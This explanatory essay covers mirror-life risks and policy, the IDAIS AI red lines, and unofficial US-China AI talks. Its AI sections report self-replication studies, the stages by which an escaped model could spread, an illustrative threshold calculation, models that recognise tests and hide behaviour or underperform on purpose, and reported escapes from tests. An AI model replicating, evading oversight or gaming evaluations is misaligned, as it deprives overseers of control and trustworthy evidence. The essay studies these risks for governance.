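Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed nucleotides. Enzymes and immune receptors work by fitting the shapes of other molecules, so they usually don't work on the reversed versions. In theory, a cell made entirely of reversed molecules would work as well as its ordinary counterpart if it had suitable food. Such a cell cannot evolve, because all its molecules would have to reverse at once, but scientists might be able to build one in a laboratory.

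*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains why mirror bacteria could be dangerous. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. To make antibodies, it usually has to cut up their proteins and display the fragments to other immune cells. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply inside a person almost unopposed, even without special adaptations for infecting people. Animals and plants may be similarly vulnerable.

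Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium. Many microscopic predators might be unable to digest it, and it might resist most of the antibiotics that rival microbes produce. Its main handicap would be a shortage of food it could use, but some nutrients have no handedness. *E. coli* can grow on these alone, so its mirror version could too. Genetic engineers could also modify it to use ordinary sugar.

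An example with invented numbers shows how a mirror bacterium could spread even if it found little food. Suppose that the ordinary bacteria in a lake double every day, but viruses and predators kill half of them, so their number stays the same. A mirror strain finds less food and grows by only 20 per cent a day. If nothing eats it and only about 5 per cent die of other causes each day, its numbers rise by about 15 per cent a day and double in five days. After 100 days, a single cell could have about a million descendants. NIH expected slow-growing laboratory bacteria to die out after an escape, but it assumed that they would die at the same rate as their competitors. A mirror bacterium might die at a lower rate.

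### The researchers who changed their minds

Scientists noticed the danger of mirror life long before anyone studied it properly. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) quotes a 1992 warning that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life". Funders still treated mirror cells as an attractive challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to design, build and "safely deploy" them. Chinese and German funders also supported mirror biology, according to the MIT Technology Review feature *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

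By 2024, many of the researchers who had attended a National Science Foundation meeting on mirror life five years earlier had turned against creating it. One was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had worked towards mirror cells. She belonged to a group of 38 researchers working in nine countries, including the United States and China. Its members included immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists as well as people who built synthetic cells. Adamala and colleagues write that most of them were sceptical at first that mirror bacteria could pose major risks, and she remembers no single moment when the group realised the danger.

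Some of the scientists who warned against mirror life were giving up a long-standing ambition, which makes the warning more credible than one from people who had always opposed the research. Their change of mind also comes close to meeting Haas's test for an epistemic community, but it is not evidence about how an immune system would respond to mirror life.

A 299-page technical report accompanied the paper in December 2024. According to McCarty and Moorhouse in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the group claimed in the report that mirror organisms could infect people fatally and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction. The group was more cautious in *Science*, saying it could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

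The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria rejected containment, which biologists had relied on for recombinant DNA. A researcher could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but it might evolve to survive without it, and high-security laboratories still have accidents. Even if the bacterium were perfectly contained, others could learn from the work how to build one, and removing the safeguards would be comparatively easy. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean with them.

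Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They said that authorities should not permit research with that goal and that funders should not support it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from producing a full mirror genome, or a full set of mirror proteins from which somebody could assemble a cell, and suggested monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components. They recommended no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, and they wanted most research on synthetic cells to continue.

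### Conferences, funders and the American rule

The authors began to organise further meetings through a body they called the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. In February 2025, participants at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed an appeal for nobody to create mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Nearly a hundred people met in Paris in June, according to The Debrief's *Scientists Fear “Mirror Life” Synthetically Produced in the Lab*. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that more than 125 people attended a meeting held by Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno, with money from NIH and the Fund. The US National Academies held a workshop that September, which they say the Fund had requested.

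These meetings spread the argument and exposed it to criticism, but they do not independently confirm it, because the people who had raised the alarm helped pay for several of them. Members of the group also took their case to policy institutes. David Relman, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, also co-wrote *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025), which the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme published. Matthew Nicotra, another member of the group, contributed to the RAND study *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which advised the US government to start work early on laws and treaties because both take a long time.

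International bodies responded quickly to the danger of mirror life, which does not yet exist. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found that mirror life has few foreseeable benefits and could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to define red lines, though neither the board nor the other two bodies can forbid an experiment.

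Funders have more power over what happens in laboratories. Ireland reports that several American funders have said they will not support attempts to create mirror life. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

The firmest rule so far is a policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this definition. An institution that fails to report such work can lose its federal grants and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years. According to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), the policy is due to take effect in mid-November.

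The footnote is good evidence that the working group influenced policy. The concept first appeared in the group's paper, then in a government rule nineteen months later. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed the wording as close to what many of the paper's authors had wanted. But the group was also lucky in its timing. The government was already writing the policy because of an older dispute about laboratories that modify viruses, which intensified greatly after the Covid-19 pandemic, so adding mirror organisms to the list took almost no extra effort.

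The rule also has a large gap, because institutions without federal funding are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. The United States Government acknowledges in another footnote that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would require legislation. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that no government has passed a law against mirror life. It also quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing supporter of tighter controls on dangerous pathogens, who thinks the American policy as a whole could be either too loose or too strict.

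### Doubts about the danger and the limits

Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, so the case against it depends on extrapolation from single molecules and ordinary microbes. IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* reports that the biochemist Michael Kay, who co-wrote the warning, said there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively. Ireland describes a doubt about whether mirror bacteria would evade the immune system. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the sugars on their surface, and the handedness of these sugars already varies among species, so the body may be better prepared than the group feared. The news site kz24.news (2026) reports that, according to British science advisers, reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

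Scientists can test part of this safely by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules without building anything that reproduces, as Adamala and colleagues suggested. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, has drawn up a list of experiments. Its computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, but Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert there, thinks immune evasion should be checked next. Reassuring results would weaken the argument considerably, but they would not show how a mirror bacterium would behave in soil or the sea, and the group wants to avoid releasing one to find out.

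Other critics worry more about the limits than about the estimate of risk. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who builds mirror-image enzymes, called for more dialogue and described science as a long history of trial and error, uncertainty and risk, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists weigh the risks of mirror life*. Researchers like him fear that a rule against mirror organisms will be extended to mirror chemistry. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by organisers of a September 2026 conference in Singapore, notes that more than twenty approved medicines contain at least one right-handed, or mirror-image, amino acid.

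The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the structures in a cell that make proteins, and a mirror version in a test tube could make mirror proteins for medicine far more easily than chemists can. It would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. WHO reports that some scientists regard it as a red line. Fady would prefer that nobody make one, but said he could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell. That condition would be hard to enforce, because the ribosome would be just as useful to someone who ignored the condition.

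### A cheap technique and a distant one

He Jiankui needed a fertility clinic, a few colleagues and some willing couples to create gene-edited babies. Creating a mirror bacterium would require large investments and several advances that nobody has made, and Ireland estimates that it is 10 to 30 years away. The few laboratories that could attempt it depend heavily on public grants, so funders can restrict this work in a way they never could with embryo editing, where private clinics can buy the materials and patients can pay.

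The two groups also asked for very different sacrifices. Some parents who carry a serious disease want healthy children genetically related to both of them, and although most can already have their embryos screened, companies expect a market for embryo editing. By contrast, almost nobody needs a mirror cell. The biologist Jack Szostak, who co-wrote the warning, said in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that one remaining motive for making one was simply the challenge. The other motive had been to mass-produce mirror molecules, which chemists can now make without mirror cells.

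The mirror-life group has had an easier task, and it also used its time better. It included scientists working in China from the beginning, whereas everyone at Napa came from the United States. It said that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, while the 2015 summit set conditions for heritable editing that an ambitious researcher could claim to have met. But nobody is known to have tried to build a mirror bacterium since the warning, so no one like He Jiankui has tested the agreement. The best evidence that it changed behaviour is that researchers scaled back or dropped projects that already had funding.

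A limit on mirror life would also have to work better than the norm against heritable embryo editing. One scientist broke that norm, and three children live with the consequences, but governments had time to tighten their laws afterward. If the 2024 paper is right, a single escape of a mirror bacterium could be irreversible.

The time available may also be shorter than they estimated. The Straits Times reports that in 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The cell has ordinary chirality, and the 2024 recommendations would allow most work of this kind. The same article cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium. Biologists have so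 far agreed to give up an organism that hardly any of them wanted. They have not agreed on a limit on mirror ribosomes, which would be the first to require many of them to give up something they want.

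## Red lines for AI from the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Since 2023, a group of scientists from China and Western countries has tried to agree on red lines for AI, which are capabilities, behaviours or uses that they say nobody should ever permit. They are asking for a bigger sacrifice than the biologists who warned against mirror life did, because companies compete to sell the skills that would let a system cross these lines, such as writing software and working alone for long periods.

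### Five meetings

Four computer scientists convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in their field. Stuart Russell directed the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu, had founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. They met colleagues in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's first AI Safety Summit.

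CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the statement that nineteen participants signed. They wanted governments to register the most capable models and companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also asked for red lines, which they did not yet specify, and for the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies.

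The later meetings followed a similar pattern, according to the series' web page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. In March 2024, the scientists spent a day in Beijing discussing technical risks and possible regulation, and agreed on a statement. The next day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. In Venice that September, they presented their proposals to a group of policymakers that included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. In July 2025, they met in Shanghai around the time of China's World AI Conference, and again spoke with officials and company executives afterwards.

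The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the hosts as an Oxford research group and the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that organises the series. The Forum accepts no money from corporate AI laboratories.

The organisers describe the participants as leading scientists and publish no other criteria for choosing them. They have also included people with political experience, such as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and a few people from companies. The head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed at Venice. The organisers list no signatory from OpenAI or Google DeepMind for the first four meetings.

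### The five Beijing red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five limits, which the signatories called non-exhaustive. The examples in the table do not come from the statement.

| Red line | What the signatories would forbid | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself, or build one at least as capable, without explicit human approval and help | A coding agent that can train its own successor without asking |
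| Power seeking | Actions that unduly increase a system's power and influence | An agent that gives itself administrator rights its task does not require |
| Help with weapons | A system that substantially increases anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | A chatbot that corrects the errors in a novice's plan for a biological weapon |
| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out, by itself, an attack that causes serious financial loss or similar harm | An agent that could shut down a hospital's network, even if it never has |
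| Deception | A system able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines | A model that can fail a hacking test on purpose |

Most of the rules concern what a system is able to do, though the one on power seeking concerns its actions. A company can train a model to refuse requests for help with hacking, but the model will still have the skill if somebody gets around the refusal. A strict reading of the cyberattack rule would therefore bar the company from building that model, even with the refusal training.

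The red line on self-improvement requires human assistance as well as human approval. Approval alone would be a weak requirement, because companies already use AI to help build the next generation of AI and can easily say that a manager approved the work. Under the signatories' wording, a laboratory in which AI systems did all the research would cross the line even if its directors had agreed to everything. The signatories did not say how much assistance was enough.

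The signatories suggested enforcing the limits through trade. Each country would regulate its own developers to a common standard, international auditors would check the regulations, and countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would bear the burden of showing that their systems would not cross the lines. Silicon UK quotes Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took part, as finding "remarkable agreement" on the red lines.

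### Safety cases and verification

The Venice meeting dealt mainly with enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes that governments set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Governments could require approval of the safety case from independent experts before the developer trained the model further or released it.

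Engineers in other dangerous industries write safety cases. A reactor designer can calculate how hot the core will get if a pump fails, because the physics is well understood. Nobody can yet do the same for a large AI model, and the Venice signatories conceded that tests give only a rough idea of what a model will do. They were asking companies for proof that may not exist for years. If governments took this demand literally, it would amount to a moratorium on the most capable systems. The signatories also wanted monitoring after release, and automatic checks that would shut a model down if someone used it outside the conditions the safety case covered.

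The signatories proposed that governments and philanthropists fund research on verification, so that one state could eventually check another's claims about its AI. The methods they listed were outside audits, tamper-resistant software records, and mechanisms in the chips themselves. If two countries agreed to declare every training run above a certain size, satellite photographs of a data centre would not show what its computers were calculating. A chip that recorded how much work it had done, without revealing the model, might let an inspector compare the total with the declared runs. The Venice group was asking for money to invent such tools, whereas the test-ban scientists of 1986 already had working seismometers to demonstrate.

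### Where a replication threshold might fall

Autonomous replication is a good test of whether a developer could apply these limits, because researchers have tried to measure it. Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that two openly available models, from Meta and Alibaba, had already crossed this red line. When given suitable tools and told to copy themselves, one model succeeded in half the trials and the other in 90 per cent. Pan later signed the Shanghai statement, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

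Copying files on a computer that researchers have provided is not very dangerous in itself. To spread against its owners' wishes, a system would have to get its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company, obtain computing power elsewhere, start a working copy there, and keep that copy running. Britain's AI Security Institute divided the problem in much the same way in *RepliBench*, a set of tests it published in 2025. The best of five models had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that lasted. Both studies used models that are now far out of date, so neither shows what current systems can do.

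Invented numbers can illustrate where a threshold might fall. Suppose that a model has escaped and each copy tries once a week to create another. It obtains computing power in 30 per cent of attempts and gets a copy working in half of those, so it produces an average of 0.15 new copies a week. If the owners of the computers find and delete copies after four weeks on average, each leaves 0.6 successors. A hundred copies become 60, then 36, and the population dies out. If copies survive for ten weeks, each leaves 1.5 successors, and the population grows. The threshold is one successor per copy, which in this example corresponds to a survival time of just under seven weeks.

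A developer could therefore measure the model's success at each stage in a sealed test environment, but not survival time, which depends on how closely cloud companies watch their machines. The same model might be safe one year and dangerous the next if those companies became careless. The first stage is no obstacle for a model whose weights anyone can download. An early-warning threshold would have to fall well below one successor per copy, perhaps at the point where a model can usually obtain computing power and start a copy without help. The Beijing wording does not settle these questions. Read literally, it prohibits what Pan's team reported in 2024, but a regulator who cared only about uncontrolled spread could allow much more.

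### Deception, then cyberattacks

Developers can only measure such abilities if the model displays them when tested. The scientists had treated deception as something to prevent when they met in Beijing, but in Shanghai they said that some existing systems were able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, so a good result becomes weaker evidence that the model is safe. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* reports the same difficulty from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a survey of research written by about 100 experts and chaired by Bengio.

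The Shanghai signatories asked that developers be required to test models before release and monitor them afterwards, that governments establish red lines an international body could verify, and that researchers look for ways to make systems safe by design instead of correcting them later. The third request is the most ambitious, and the most useful if deception is common, because repeated testing may only teach a model to hide its behaviour better.

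In London, the group narrowed its focus to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The full statement appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories predicted that within a year, criminals and other private actors with very little capacity would gain some of the hacking abilities of states. They said that leading models could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser.

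The London statement does not use the term "red line". The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to put these in a legal compact rather than rely on voluntary promises. They also wanted companies to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models and to check the identity of other users. These are sensible precautions for models that already exist. But in 2024 the group had said that no system should be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, and two years later it was advising companies on who should be allowed to use systems with advanced hacking abilities.

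### How much the dialogues have influenced

The organisers' claims are the weakest evidence of influence. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by FAR.AI, the non-profit that helped to start the series, reports that Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm about the Beijing statement. Officials can easily express enthusiasm at a meeting, and the organisers do not report that any official changed a policy afterwards.

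There is better evidence that the participants have access. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American institute that favours strict limits on AI, identifies dialogue signatories among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' government AI safety institutes. The consultants of 1946 had no such contacts in Moscow. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), who studied the association for the Carnegie Endowment, expect its progress to affect how people discuss frontier AI risks in China and abroad. All four convenors of the dialogues also sit on the steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), another international statement on AI safety.

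Similar wording in official speeches is weaker evidence of influence. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early-warning and emergency response systems, all of which resemble the Venice proposals. But MIRI dates China's willingness to discuss global AI governance to 2017 at the latest, six years before the first dialogue. *Special Edition*, a newsletter report on the 2025 conference, also records a warning about self-improving AI from Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo that April. Chinese leaders were hearing about these risks from several people, so it is hard to credit any one group with the wording.

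Company policies look more like the Beijing list. By 2025 twelve large developers had published or updated safety frameworks, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). Some promised to stop development or tighten security if a model could help make biological weapons or replicate by itself. But companies had started working on these risks before the Beijing list. OpenAI let outside evaluators test GPT-4 for self-replication before releasing it in March 2023, and Anthropic published its first framework that September. The Venice signatories said they were building on such policies, so the scientists and the companies probably borrowed about equally from each other.

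Zhipu AI is the most suggestive case of the dialogues' influence. Its chief executive signed the Beijing statement in March 2024. Two months later, at a government summit in Seoul, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The timing is consistent with that influence, and the chief executive had a say in both decisions. But the other fifteen companies made the same promise, and most had no connection with the dialogues. The evidence supports the view that the meetings helped make these ideas respectable among Chinese specialists, but not that they produced any particular rule.

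### The Global Call and its deadline

In September 2025, a much larger group of more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits by the end of 2026. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton (another Turing Award winner), several former heads of state, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk did not sign.

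The signatories wanted to restrict both what people do with AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons, and what AI systems do, such as self-replicating. They suggested that countries draft red lines, scientists publish standards for checking them, and international forums endorse them before treaty negotiations began. More detailed work followed at a meeting in Athens. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists seven areas for red lines, from the manipulation of children to autonomous weapons. This longer list attracts more supporters but also gives governments more to disagree about. The paper cautions that the participants did not fully agree on the specific proposals.

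In July 2026 diplomats met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It was the first meeting of all UN members devoted to the subject, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that more than 1,500 written submissions preceded it. Most groups ranked safety first, and only governments put building countries' own AI capacity first. The American delegate spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. Even people who wanted an ambitious result expected it to take longer than the Call allowed. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had recommended a global framework for testing frontier AI, but said the work would have to continue through the second UN dialogue.

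That September, the United States and China also agreed to begin an official dialogue on AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, 2026). Six American companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, but it has no formal means of enforcement. Neither agreement set a binding international red line. On 13 October, eleven weeks before the Call's deadline for governments, about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee how developers contain models capable of cyberattacks (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act is binding. It prohibits some uses of AI and obliges developers of the most capable models to assess their risks, but it applies only to systems on the European market.

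### A UN panel that cannot propose limits

The UN now has its own expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. It has forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and the selection must balance regions and sexes. The dialogues have no such rules, so their organisers can invite whoever they think most useful.

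The panel also has a different task, which is to summarise each year the evidence on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI outside the military. Its reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, so the panel can assess how close AI systems are to replicating themselves but cannot recommend that governments prohibit self-replication. The dialogue participants can recommend whatever they like. Governments may have more difficulty dismissing the panel's findings because they chose its members, although the United States opposed its appointment. The two could complement each other if the panel established what AI systems can do and an unofficial group proposed how to respond.

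### Objections to the red lines

Critics complained early that the statements were vague. Futurism wrote that the Venice signatories said much about reducing risks but relatively little about what exactly those risks were. The Beijing list depends on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", which honest regulators could interpret very differently. The scientists had anticipated this criticism in the Beijing statement, writing that researchers should turn the lines into precise tests before any system was likely to cross them. This was reasonable in March 2024, but two years later in London they were still asking governments and developers to set the thresholds. In its first letter, by contrast, Paul Berg's committee described the experiments it wanted to stop.

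More research would not remove the difficulty entirely. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to decide together which abilities to test and what evidence to require, but considers it naive to think that verification could remove all politics from technology. Where to put a red line is a political choice. For example, a strict limit on openly released models would burden Chinese developers more than American ones, because Chinese companies release more of their best models openly.

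The membership is open to criticism too. The signatories of the first four statements came mostly from China, North America and Britain, and the organisers list nobody from an institution in India, Africa or Latin America. A small group that wants to influence Washington and Beijing has good reason to concentrate on the countries that build the most capable systems, as the Doty group did with nuclear weapons, but that reason will not persuade the governments that ranked capacity first in Geneva. The agreement that impressed Ord is also less surprising because the participants had accepted an invitation to discuss extreme risks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign the October 2026 letter, and attributes recent incidents with AI systems mainly to poor engineering.

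Nobody can currently enforce the red lines. The scientists proposed denying market access to countries that failed an audit. This could work only if the United States and China both took part, and each would be reluctant to let auditors judge its leading companies. Bengio told Transformer in February 2026 that an agreement was in countries' rational interest because each wants the others to follow rules, and he compared it with the management of nuclear risks. The motives are comparable, but the nuclear powers could count each other's missiles from space before they agreed to limit them.

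The last objection is that the most capable systems may already have crossed some of the lines. If the London statement is right about what models can do to operating systems, models are at least close to breaking the Beijing rule on cyberattacks. The October letter followed incidents in which models had escaped poorly secured tests and broken into outside computers. Supporters can reply that a limit is still useful after someone has crossed it, as laws against theft are. This reply works better for behaviour, which a developer can correct, than for abilities. A company can withdraw a model it controls, but not one whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

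## Unofficial US–China talks on AI

In 2023, Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated arms control with Moscow in the 1970s, called on the United States and China to begin arms control for AI. By then, American and Chinese experts had been discussing AI and national security in private for several years. The two governments have since agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons and that each will warn the other about serious AI incidents. Some of the experts say their talks helped bring about these agreements.

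### Kissinger and Allison's proposal

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, came out of two years of discussions with a group of technology leaders, whom the article does not name.

The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but both wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists and other countries, and both eventually accepted limits on their own forces. Kissinger and Allison argued from this history that Washington and Beijing could find similar common interests in AI. They thought the opportunity would be brief, because it depended on these two countries being the only ones able to train the most advanced models.

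They rejected more drastic ideas, including Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI. They thought these ideas resembled earlier proposals for nuclear weapons, which had failed because they required leading states to give up sovereignty. They wrote that no great power had ever forgone a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. The ABM Treaty, which they mention themselves, is a partial exception. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defences while each still feared the other's missiles, though both kept the right to continue developing such defences.

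Kissinger and Allison wanted Biden and Xi to discuss AI privately around a summit in San Francisco that November. The leaders would then create an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists. The group would be modelled on Track Two talks, and its members would not have their governments' formal endorsement. Official negotiations would come later, followed eventually by an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

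Verification is the weakest part of the plan. Kissinger and Allison acknowledged that nuclear limits emerged where each side could check on the other, and that AI is much harder to observe because nobody can count it as they can missiles. They did not explain what an agency's inspectors would look for. Readers also can't judge how far the unnamed technology leaders influenced the article, which praises the major AI companies for recognising their responsibilities to humanity.

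Biden and Xi met near San Francisco that November, and their officials held talks on AI the following year. The leaders did not create the advisory group, but private organisations were already running similar meetings.

### Who meets and what they can discuss

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts twelve Track Two dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, according to a September 2026 article by the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel in the newsletter ChinaTalk. One of the longest-running deals with AI and national security. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), by Ryan Hass and David Edelman, draws on their seven years of experience in that dialogue, so the dialogue must have begun in about 2019.

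Think tanks and universities organise most of these meetings. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, lists organisers including the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, whose meetings include a dialogue on economics that also covers AI. The participants include former diplomats, retired officers and academics. The meetings follow no common timetable. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, attended several in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, when the National Committee expected to hold its next one within a couple of months.

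Sacks told NPR that people can discuss sensitive issues more candidly in these meetings because they don't have to reach a public consensus. The scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety publish statements, so they have to find wording that everyone will sign. A private group can leave a disagreement unresolved and return to it. But outsiders cannot check who first suggested an idea, and when participants later claim to have influenced a government, they are often the only witnesses.

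Governments can also use unofficial talks to try out ideas. China cut off military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Sarah Beran, the senior China official on Biden's National Security Council at the time, told NPR that the US side had floated ideas in Track Two meetings about how military talks might resume, at what level and on which subjects. Officials then took the ideas back into formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restart the talks.

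Beran's account is good evidence that the private meetings were useful, because she was inside the government that used them. But in her account, the ideas came from officials and the experts helped convey them. In Adler's theory, experts invent a concept and a government then adopts it. The Doty group came closer to this when, in Moscow, its American members explained the case against missile defence.

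### Nuclear weapons and the statement of November 2024

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has taken part in Track Two talks on military AI, told NPR that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level".

The dates are compatible with his claim. The dialogue that Hass and Edelman described had been going on for about five years, long enough for specialists on both sides to become familiar with the idea. Unofficial talks also continued while China refused official military talks.

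However, the United States didn't need persuading. In 2022 it had publicly committed, with Britain and France, to keeping humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, and in spring 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to do the same. The question is why China agreed to make a joint statement with the United States. Private discussions may have helped Chinese specialists see that the proposal was not a trick, but officials were discussing the subject too. Kimmel writes that the two governments set up a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024.

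The public evidence for Shanahan's claim is mostly his own word. The KPBS report cites no document showing that the wording passed from a private meeting to the negotiators, and quotes no Chinese official who says the experts changed his mind. Shanahan knows the talks well, but he has a personal reason to think they mattered. The word "only" is the hardest part of his claim to accept, because the statement required little of either leader. Xi, whose party insists on its command of the armed forces, probably did not want to let a machine start a nuclear war. Biden had two months left in office and a good reason to want an agreement. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that Track Two participants made agreement easier because they had already worked on a subject the leaders could agree on without giving up much.

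The statement had no visible effect on either country's forces. It did not define human control or provide any way to check compliance, and neither government had announced a plan to give up that control. It also left open how much a human decision could depend on information from AI.

*Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline* (Kahn, 2026) recounts a CNN report that the American military nearly seized a Chinese ship in the Middle East in 2026. An AI model had combined secret intelligence with public data and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft with armed personnel had already taken off when somebody found the mistake. People made the decisions throughout, so a rule requiring a human decision would not have prevented the operation. A useful rule would also have to specify how officers should check a model's conclusions.

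### The official talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi revived official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Two months later, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had announced few details. On 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and said they would hold further talks about a hotline for AI incidents that raise national security concerns.

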